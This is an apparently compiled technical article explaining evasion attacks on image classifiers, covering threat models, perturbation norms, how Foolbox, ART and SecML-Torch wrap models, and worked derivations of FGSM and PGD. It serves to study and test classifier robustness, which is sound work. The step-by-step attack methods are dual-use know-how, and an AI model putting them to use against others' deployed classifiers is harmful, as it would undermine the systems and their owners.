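# Evasion attacks on image classifiers: how adversarial-example toolkits implement gradient-based attacks

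## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. In images, the change is often too faint to notice, and a person would give the altered image the same label as the original. An evasion attack is a procedure for producing such inputs after the model has been trained, without changing the model. Researchers run evasion attacks to test how robust a classifier is, often using implementations from open-source libraries such as Foolbox, CleverHans or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

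### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software divides it by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The network then passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one raw score per class. These scores are called logits (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The software treats these results as probabilities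 and chooses the class with the largest one as the label.

Suppose a three-class model computes logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model's label is cat. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11, so the label becomes dog.

A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's output is, given the correct answer. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In the example it rises from 0.42 to 0.91. Attacks use the loss because it changes slightly with each pixel, so the attacker can tell which direction to change the image in. The predicted label doesn't provide this information because it stays the same under almost every tiny change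 to the image and then switches abruptly.

### The input gradient

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The training software computes this gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss backwards. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and continues the same calculation back to the pixels. The resulting input gradient has one entry per pixel value. The entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss, and its size shows how strongly the loss would respond. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently.

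Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe about the simplest gradient-based attack possible. The attacker picks a wrong class, then repeatedly computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image and adds a small multiple of it to the image until the wrong class has the highest score.

For small models one can write the input gradient out by hand, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, did in a paper that first appeared in 2013. If a classifier's score is just a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, the same for every image. For a network with one hidden layer and S-shaped (sigmoid) activations, the entry for pixel *i* is

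g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here g is the network's output between 0 and 1, hₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The factor g(1 − g) is never more than 0.25, and it is close to zero when g is close to 0 or 1. At g = 0.999, for example, it is about 0.001. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The neural networks looked much more robust than the other models only because the gradient was close to zero for most of the malicious files, which stopped the search after a few steps. Adding a second term that directed the search towards regions full of legitimate files allowed it to continue.

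### The formal definition and the size of a change

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

- f(x + δ) ≠ y,
- ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition sets the budget, ε, and the third is the box constraint, which keeps pixel values within the range an image can have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify the budget on the grounds that a small enough change should leave the image's true class as it was, so a new label must be an error. They also note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly. If existing mistakes count as successes, an attack on a classifier that is 80% accurate has a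 20% success rate before it changes any image.

The bars in ‖δ‖ₚ stand for a norm, a measure of size, and p says which one. For p of 1 or more, the norm is the p-th root of Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ, and L∞ is what this approaches as p grows. Take a grey-scale image of four pixels and change them by +8, −4, 0 and +1 grey levels:

| Norm | What it measures | In grey levels | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
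| L1 | total change | 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13 | 0.051 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(64 + 16 + 0 + 1) = 9 | 0.035 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 8 | 0.031 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, though researchers call it one. For colour images, it also needs a convention for counting changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

The most common budget in this literature is ε = 8/255 under L∞. The attacker can change every colour value in the image at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps up or down. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 can only end between 242 and 255, because the box constraint caps it at 255.

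The same number describes a perturbation of a very different size under another norm. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels has an L∞ size of 0.031, an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same shift has an L2 size of about 12.

Budgets also vary with the data. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, list CIFAR-10 defences built for L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. The corresponding defences for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, were built for 16/255, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still treat that budget as common practice for ImageNet. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. They argued that each MNIST pixel in effect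 records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read digits with that much distortion. These budgets are conventions about how much change ought not to matter, not measurements of what people can see, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues argue for this on scientific grounds as much as on security grounds. Without a threat model, they argue, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the image.

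The goal is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

On access, the literature has settled on four situations, which Dong and colleagues set out as follows:

| Access | What the attacker can use |
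|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | architecture, weights, input gradients and the details of any defence |
| Scores | the probabilities that the model returns for each query |
| Label only | the predicted class for each query |
| None (transfer) | a surrogate model of the attacker's own, with no need to query the target |

The white-box case has barely changed in a decade. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the attacker knows the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients, and may add any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, but cannot change the training data or the weights. Few outsiders have that much access to a commercial system. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every attacker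 with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

At the other end, *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes a label-only attacker, who sees the predicted class for each query but no scores. The attacker must reach a preset target class within a budget ε and using at most Q queries. Even this attacker starts with one or more images that the model already places in the target class.

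The taxonomy closest to an official vocabulary is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It agrees with the table on the main points. Its two main classes of black-box evasion are score-based and decision-based (label-only) attacks, and its white-box attacks may be targeted or untargeted. However, it counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, although gradient attacks on a finished model do not need that data. It also has a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or having data drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Transfer attacks can fall into either the black-box or the gray-box category. Wang and colleagues class them as black-box because the attacker never interacts with the target, but Dong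 and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data, which makes the attack gray-box by NIST's definition. When a paper reports a "black-box" result, it helps to check what knowledge and access the attacker had.

In nearly all work on images, the attacker may make any change that satisfies the norm budget and the box constraint. A further assumption, often unstated, is that the attacker writes pixel values directly into the model's input, with no camera in between. A later section discusses how well these assumptions match real attackers.

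### Two optimisation problems

With a threat model in place, finding an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem, and there are two ways to pose it. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

A minimum-norm attack takes the error as given and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

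minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

For a targeted attack with target class t, the first problem becomes minimising loss(x + δ, t), and the condition in the second becomes f(x + δ) = t. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as opposite ends of a trade-off between a confident error and a small perturbation.

Both formulations date from 2013, when two groups independently developed gradient-based evasion. The idea of fooling a classifier is older, and Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work in the mid-2000s on linear spam filters.

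Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem. Their classifiers gave each input a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and the attacker lowered the score as far as possible while staying within a distance d_max of the original input. The attacker kept going after the score crossed zero because a defender could defeat an attack that stopped there by moving the threshold slightly. Their algorithm takes small steps down the gradient and, whenever a step lands too far from the original, projects the result back to the edge of the allowed region.

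"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" first demonstrates the attack on MNIST, against a linear model trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The L1 budget was 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about twenty of the 784 pixels from black to white, and the attack changed the image in steps of 10 levels. The altered 3 was reliably misclassified as a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. In the PDF experiments, the inputs were keyword counts, and an attacker can add keywords to a file but not safely remove them. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords was enough to evade the linear detector almost every time. An attack using a surrogate trained on 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the target.

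Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the minimum-norm problem and the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest L2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping its pixels in range. They could not solve this directly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet model, labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two grey levels.

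Their MNIST results show that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, so the amount of noise alone does not explain the errors. For one small network, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. The input gradient supplies the direction for the attack.

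Neither problem has a practical exact solution for a deep network, as Dong and colleagues note, so every attack in a library is an approximation. If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the model once. If it finds none, either none exists within the budget or the search missed one, as happened with the flat gradients in the PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, that a weak attack gives a bound too loose to be useful, and that only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

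## How a toolkit connects an attack to a model

The model, which the two optimisation problems in the previous section treat as a function the attacker can evaluate, is in practice a program written in a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. The attack is a separate program that needs the model's outputs and, in most cases, its input gradient. Attack libraries usually connect the two with a wrapper, an object that holds the user's model and offers every attack the same few operations. A mistake in setting up the wrapper can make an attack several times weaker without causing an error message.

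Six libraries illustrate the main designs. CleverHans was the first, and for years it worked only with TensorFlow. Foolbox followed in 2017. Its developers, Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), say in *Foolbox Native* that it was the first to support several frameworks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM and now belongs to a Linux Foundation project, also supports several frameworks, and it covers attacks on training data as well as evasion. Torchattacks and Adversarial Library support only PyTorch, so they avoid most of the translation work. SecML-Torch, the newest, is also for PyTorch and can run attacks from Foolbox and Adversarial Library as well as its own.

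### One call, from model to altered images

With Foolbox 3, an attack on a PyTorch model takes a few lines:

```python
wrapped = PyTorchModel(net.eval(), bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=stats)
attack = LinfPGD()
raw, altered, success = attack(wrapped, images, labels, epsilons=[0, 8/255])
```

The first line wraps the network together with the range of valid pixel values and the normalisation the network expects. The second selects projected gradient descent (PGD) under L∞ as the attack, which the next section explains. The third runs the attack on a batch of images with their correct labels, once for each budget in the list.

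The attack repeatedly passes the current images to the wrapper, which normalises them and feeds them to the network. The framework computes the input gradient, and the attack uses it to change the images while keeping them within the budget and the pixel range. At the end, the user gets the raw images, the same images clipped to the budget, and a table showing which of them the model misclassifies.

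The zero in the list of budgets checks the setup. With a budget of zero, the attack cannot change the image, so its only "successes" should be images the model already got wrong. ART's developers added support for a zero budget so that users could run this check, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a software security database.

### Pixel range and normalisation

The valid pixel range is usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Foolbox requires the user to specify this range, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes it optional. If the user doesn't set it, an attack has no box constraint to enforce.

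The range also determines the unit of the perturbation budget, ε. PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module has a default ε of 0.3. On a 0–1 scale, that is 76 grey levels, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. It is less than a third of one grey level on a 0–255 scale, so the attack will have almost no effect.

Most image networks also expect normalised inputs. Their training code subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides the result by a standard deviation, and test images need the same treatment. Foolbox's script *single attack pytorch resnet18* attacks ResNet-18, a widely used ImageNet network, and gives the wrapper averages of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, with standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. ART's wrapper takes a number to subtract and a number to divide by. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*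 (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) states that the wrapper always applies them before doing anything else with the data.

When the wrapper handles normalisation, the attack works on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The wrapper converts each pixel value x to z = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is the gradient with respect to z divided by s, and the framework does this division automatically during backpropagation.

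Now suppose that a user reuses a data-loading script from training, which normalises the images as it reads them. The user passes these images to the attack with ε = 8/255 and leaves the wrapper's normalisation blank. The budget then limits the change in z, and with a standard deviation of about 0.25 the change in the original pixel is at most

Δx = s · Δz = 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255

The attacker can change each value by two grey levels instead of the intended eight. With ResNet-18's own standard deviations, the limit is about 1.8 levels. The model will look more robust than it is, but its accuracy on unaltered images will be unaffected because the network still receives correctly normalised inputs. Normalising twice is easier to spot because it distorts the inputs and usually lowers that accuracy. A more direct test is to convert the altered images back to grey levels and measure the largest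 change, which should be close to 8 for an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255.

The same user has probably also stated the wrong pixel range. Normalised red values for ResNet-18 run from about −2.1 to 2.2, so a range of 0 to 1 excludes every value below the average. If the library clips to that range as its last step, it raises all of those values to the average, by as much as 124 grey levels. If it projects onto the budget last, the change stays small, but those pixels always get brighter, regardless of the gradient.

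Attacking normalised images is valid if the user also converts the budget and the range. For the red channel, ε becomes (8/255)/0.229, or about 0.137, and the other two channels need slightly different values. ART allows this by accepting an array instead of a single number for both settings. Foolbox has a function that changes a wrapped model's range and updates the preprocessing to match.

### Outputs, evaluation mode and labels

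ART accepts models that return logits, probabilities or anything else, but its documentation recommends logits. One reason is that PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function applies softmax itself, so softmax runs twice if the model already ends with it. In the cat-and-dog example from the previous section, the loss would rise from 0.80 to 1.04 instead of from 0.42 to 0.91, about half as much for the same change to the image. Softmax can also make it impossible to tell how far ahead the leading class is. Logits of 20, 0 and 0 and logits of 40, 0 and 0 both give a top probability that rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

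Some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off units at random, and batch normalisation rescales values using statistics from the current batch of images. If the network stays in training mode, its gradients are noisy and an image's predicted label can depend on the other images in its batch. Foolbox's example script therefore switches the model to evaluation mode before wrapping it, and ART's gradient function switches to evaluation mode by default.

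Labels can cause a less obvious error. Foolbox's call includes the labels, but ART makes them optional for PGD. If the user leaves them out, ART uses the model's predictions instead. According to the documentation, this avoids "label leaking", in which a perturbation computed from the true label carries information about that label. A model trained on such images can learn to exploit that information.

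Using predicted labels, however, can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose the model mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog. An attack that starts from the predicted label tries to move the image away from "dog", and may lead the model to classify it correctly as a cat. If the user then compares the new predictions with the true labels, this image counts as correctly classified under attack, even though the model had misclassified the original. The user can avoid this by supplying the true labels, or by counting every image that the model misclassified at the start as a failure of the model.

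In a targeted attack, the labels the user passes to ART are the target classes, and a separate setting makes the attack move towards them. If the user forgets that setting, the attack moves away from the target.

ART's PGD attack processes 32 images at a time by default, which limits memory use. If the model is in evaluation mode and the attack involves no randomness, the batch size should not affect the results.

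### Three ways to share attack code

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), wrappers are called estimators. The most general one, in the *art.estimators* module, describes any machine-learning model, and more specific ones add abilities such as predicting classes or computing gradients. Each attack specifies the abilities it needs. PGD needs the gradient of the loss, NewtonFool also needs a gradient for each class, and HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needs only predictions. A user who has only a prediction function can wrap it as a black-box classifier and run HopSkipJump on it, but not PGD. These requirements largely correspond to the levels of access in a threat model. ART also has a wrapper that lets gradient attacks run without the true gradient by estimating it from randomly shifted copies of the image. A later section covers such methods.

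Early versions of Foolbox and ART passed data between attack and model as NumPy arrays, the standard format for numerical work in Python. This let the same attack work with every framework but made it slower. Rauber and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ART was still slowed down in this way. Their claim is now out of date, because ART has separate versions of PGD for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and its PyTorch wrapper can compute gradients directly on PyTorch's data type.

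The drawback is duplicated code. In one old release, PGD used the wrong labels to calculate the success rate it logged. Release notes copied by PyUp show that the mistake was in both the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, so the developers had to fix it twice.

Foolbox 3 uses EagerPy, a library from the same research group that provides one set of operations for PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy data. The developers rewrote every attack with EagerPy, so each attack needs only one implementation and runs at the framework's native speed. In ART, the user gives the wrapper a loss function and the wrapper returns the gradient, whereas in Foolbox 3 the wrapper returns logits and the attack supplies the loss. Foolbox 3 users therefore have one fewer setting to get wrong, but their model must output logits.

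SecML-Torch lets the user choose whose code to run. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* (version 1.1.1) offers one PGD call with three possible implementations, called backends:

| Backend | Norms for PGD | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | L1, L2, L∞ | the default |
| Adversarial Library | L∞ | choice of three losses, and restarts |
| SecML-Torch's own | L1, L2, L∞ | can record measurements during the attack |

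SecML-Torch's own version builds the attack from parts that a researcher can replace individually, including a starting point, a loss, an optimiser, a rule for processing the gradient and separate constraints for the budget and the pixel range. According to its documentation, the basic installation includes only the library's own attacks and the PyTorch wrappers. In version 1.1.1, a user with the basic installation who doesn't choose a backend therefore gets an error that Foolbox is missing.

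A single interface makes implementations easy to compare, but their results still differ. A later section reports by how much.

### Releases and maintenance

An attack library has to adapt when frameworks change their interfaces. On 1 December 2026, the current release of Foolbox was 3.3.4. According to its description, the developers test with PyTorch 1.10.1, released in December 2021, and newer versions should generally work.

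As of June 2026, ART's latest release was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to the download statistics on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. More than a third of recent downloads were of older versions. ART 1.20.0 removed support for the TensorFlow 1 and MXNet frameworks, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, but the online documentation still describes wrappers for both.

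SecML-Torch had reached version 1.4 by April 2026. For Adversarial Library, the package index Ecosyste.ms lists a single version, from October 2024.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined the maintenance of such software more widely. They started with 11 known tools, searched GitHub for more, and ended with 28, some of them for text or malware rather than images. They counted a project as active if its main branch had received at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner.

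Five of the six libraries in this section were in the study; Adversarial Library was not. The attack counts include types other than evasion.

| Library | First and last commit | GitHub stars | Attacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017–2025 | 5,784 | 74 | active |
| CleverHans | 2016–2023 | 6,402 | 18 | inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017–2024 | 2,936 | 55 | inactive |
| Torchattacks | 2019–2023 | 2,135 | 34 | inactive |
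| SecML-Torch | 2023–2025 | 102 | 5 | active |

Popular toolkits aren't necessarily well maintained. CleverHans has more GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, than any other tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023.

Projects became inactive a median of 40.63 months after their first commit, an estimate that accounts for the five projects still active. The paper counts a project as inactive starting 180 days after its last commit, so the typical project stopped changing about six months earlier. This probably explains why one passage gives the median as 34.7 months. The researchers estimated that 30% of projects would still be active after five years.

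Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive library can still be usable. A mature library may need few changes, and its developers may be working outside the main branch. The mathematics of a gradient attack also stays valid when a framework changes. Foolbox counts as inactive, yet SecML-Torch, an active project, used it as the default for PGD in version 1.1.1. However, old code may fail with a new framework version or lack newer attacks.

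Recent commits don't guarantee quality either. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a critical vulnerability (severity 9.8 out of 10) in ART up to version 1.20.1. One component loads model weight files without a safety setting, so a malicious file could run code on the tester's computer. That component is part of ART's integration with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, and three-line calls like the one described above do not use it.

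Owotogbe and colleagues advise anyone who relies on a robustness test to record the library's exact release or commit, the framework version and the attack's settings. For the attacks in this section, those settings should include the pixel range, the normalisation and the source of the labels, because ε alone does not determine how far the attack could change the image.

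## The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, is about the simplest attack for a fixed budget. It computes the input gradient once and shifts every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in the previous section's three-line call, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient before each one.

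### The best single step

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a linear function:

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Here g is the input gradient at the original image x. The attacker can't change the first term, so they maximize Σ gᵢδᵢ within the budget.

An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, to a change of at most ε. The attacker can therefore maximise each term in the sum on its own, by adding ε where gᵢ is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

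δ = ε · sign(g)

This raises the approximate loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|, which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

The L∞ constraint limits only the largest change to any pixel, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss can change by the full ε without reducing how much the others can change. For an image of three pixels with the gradient (−2, 1, 4), the sign step is (−ε, ε, ε), which raises the loss by 2ε + ε + 4ε = 7ε to first order. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also ε, is (−0.5ε, 0.25ε, ε) and raises it by only 5.25ε.

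The sum also explains why random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size a, the sign step raises the loss by 3,072εa. With random signs, most of the terms cancel and the loss typically changes by only √3,072 · εa, which is about 55 times smaller.

An L2 budget is shared between pixels, so changing one leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ gᵢδᵢ is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the direction of g, so the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε. An L1 budget limits the total change, and the best step puts all of it on the pixel with the largest gradient entry.

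| Norm | Best step | Gain | Gain for g = (−2, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | 7ε |
| L2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | 4.58ε |
| L1 | ε on the pixel with the largest entry, with that entry's sign | ε‖g‖∞ | 4ε |

The gains aren't comparable across rows, because the same ε allows a much larger change under L∞ than under L1.

Élie Goudout, a contributor to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), gave a formula that covers all three cases in a proposed code change, GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*. For any p of 1 or more, with q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, entry i of the best step is

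δᵢ = ε · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q/p) · sign(gᵢ)

The change also corrected ART's L1 step, which had divided the gradient by its L1 norm and so spread the budget over all the pixels. In the example, the gain from that step is (4 + 1 + 16)ε/7 = 3ε instead of 4ε. The GitHub report that prompted the fix, *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, makes the same comparison in general terms. It omits a square in one of the two gains, but its conclusion is correct.

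A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class, so its step has the opposite sign from that of an untargeted attack. The targeted L∞ formula in Nicolae and colleagues has the minus sign, but their formula for L1 and L2 lacks it, and implementing it as written would move the image away from the target.

### A model with three pixels

The whole attack can be worked out by hand on a small linear model. Let the margin, the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, be

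m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 4x₃ + 3.31

The model's classification is correct as long as m is positive. For the image (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), m = 1.00 − 0.20 − 3.92 + 3.31 = 0.19.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient is (−2, 1, 4) times the probability of the wrong class, about 0.45 here. That probability is positive, so FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the other two.

At ε = 0.03, the step lowers the margin by 7 × 0.03 = 0.21, to −0.02, and the label changes. But the step also moves x₃ to 1.01, which is not a valid pixel value. Clipping x₃ to 1 limits its increase to 0.02, so the margin falls by only 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.17, to 0.02, and the attack fails.

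In this case no other attack could succeed either. The model is linear and both limits apply to each pixel separately, so the clipped FGSM step is the best possible perturbation. An adversarial example exists only if ε is more than (0.19 − 0.08)/3, or about 0.037. Without the limit on pixel values, the threshold would be 0.19/7, or about 0.027.

At ε = 0.04, PGD with steps of 0.01 goes as follows:

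| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The first two steps each lower the margin by 0.07. After that, x₃ can't rise any further, and each later step lowers the margin by only 0.03. A single FGSM step of 0.04 ends at the same image, with a margin of −0.01. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so recomputing it provides no new information.

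### Why repeating the step helps

Real networks aren't linear, and a gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attack computed it. Suppose the margin depends on how far the attacker shifts one pixel, t, as

m = 0.010 − t + 20t²

At t = 0 the margin's slope is −1, so FGSM with ε = 0.04 brightens the pixel by the full 0.04. The model still classifies the image correctly, with a margin of 0.002, because the step passed the margin's lowest point and the margin had started to rise again. Projected gradient descent with steps of 0.01 reaches a margin of 0.002 after one step and −0.002 after two, so the predicted label changes.

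The third step goes to t = 0.03, where the slope is positive, so the fourth goes back to 0.02. The attack then alternates between these two points without reaching the minimum at 0.025. *WITCHCRAFT* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative FGSM attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size. To address this, it draws the step size at random, while other attacks adapt the step size as they run.

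Recomputing the gradient also helps when an image has thousands of pixels, because how one pixel affects the loss depends on the values of the others, so the sign of a gradient entry can change during the attack. FGSM uses the original signs throughout, while an iterative attack can reverse a change that no longer helps. However, each step of an iterative attack requires a forward and a backward pass. Nicolae and colleagues note that FGSM's single gradient computation makes it popular for adversarial training, which trains a model on large numbers of adversarial examples.

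Under L2, taking several steps can help even on a linear model. With an L2 budget of 0.06, a single step on the three-pixel image would raise x₃ by 0.052, but clipping limits the increase to 0.02. The clipped perturbation has a length of 0.035, so more than 40% of the budget is unused, and the margin is still 0.045. PGD with steps of 0.01 keeps changing the other two pixels after x₃ reaches its limit, which reduces the margin to 0.001 after ten steps and −0.008 after eleven.

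### The full loop

PGD puts these pieces together:

```
x' = x + random perturbation within the budget     (or just x)
x' = clip x' to the pixel range
repeat T times:
    logits = model(x')                              forward pass
    L      = loss(logits, y)
    g      = gradient of L with respect to x'       backward pass
    x'     = x' + α · direction(g)                  step
    δ      = project(x' − x) onto the budget        projection
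    x'     = clip (x + δ) to the pixel range        clipping
return x'
```

The step size is α, and direction(g) is sign(g) for L∞ or g/‖g‖₂ for L2. The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent", though increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

Projection replaces a perturbation that exceeds the budget with the nearest one that satisfies it, where "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance:

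- L∞: limit each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε.
- L2: multiply δ by the smaller of 1 and ε/‖δ‖₂.
- L1: if the total change exceeds ε, reduce the size of every δᵢ by the same amount τ, stopping at zero, with τ chosen so that the total is exactly ε.

For L1, scaling the perturbation by a constant, as in the L2 case, gives a valid perturbation but not the nearest one. For example, if δ = (3, 1) and the budget is 2, scaling gives (1.5, 0.5), which is 1.58 away from δ, while the correct projection is (2, 0), which is 1.41 away. Goudout's change to ART kept a faster, "suboptimal" projection as the default. The library already had an exact one elsewhere, but users of the attack classes had no setting to select it.

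Pixel values must also stay within their valid range. Under L∞, the two limits give each pixel a single allowed interval, so clipping to one and then the other finds the nearest allowed point. Under L2 or L1, clipping after projection never exceeds the budget, since it only moves values back towards the original image. But the result may not be the nearest point that satisfies both limits, and it can leave part of the budget unused, as in the L2 example above.

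*Constrained Gradient Descent*, a paper about an alternative attack, points out that projecting an image back within the budget can also work against misclassification. If a step changes two pixels whose effects depend on each other and projection cancels one of the changes, the other may no longer raise the loss.

### One algorithm, two names

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed the basic iterative method (BIM) in 2016, and Madry and colleagues proposed PGD in 2017. Accounts of how the two differ vary between libraries. CleverHans implements both in one class, which runs BIM when it starts from the original image and PGD when it starts from a random point. An older version of Foolbox's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, likewise describes BIM as PGD without a random start. Nicolae and colleagues instead write that PGD differs by projecting after every iteration, but their description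 of BIM includes the same projection.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) uses zero random starts by default in its projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. CleverHans calls PGD without a random start the basic iterative method (BIM), so ART's default PGD is BIM by that definition. Papers that report "PGD" should therefore also report whether the attack started from a random point.

### Random starts

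Without a random start, PGD follows the same path every time, so rerunning it won't help if that path ends at a point where the loss is high but the label hasn't changed. Random starts give different paths, so the user can run the attack several times and count the model as fooled if any run succeeds. They also move the first gradient calculation away from the original image, where the gradient may be uninformative.

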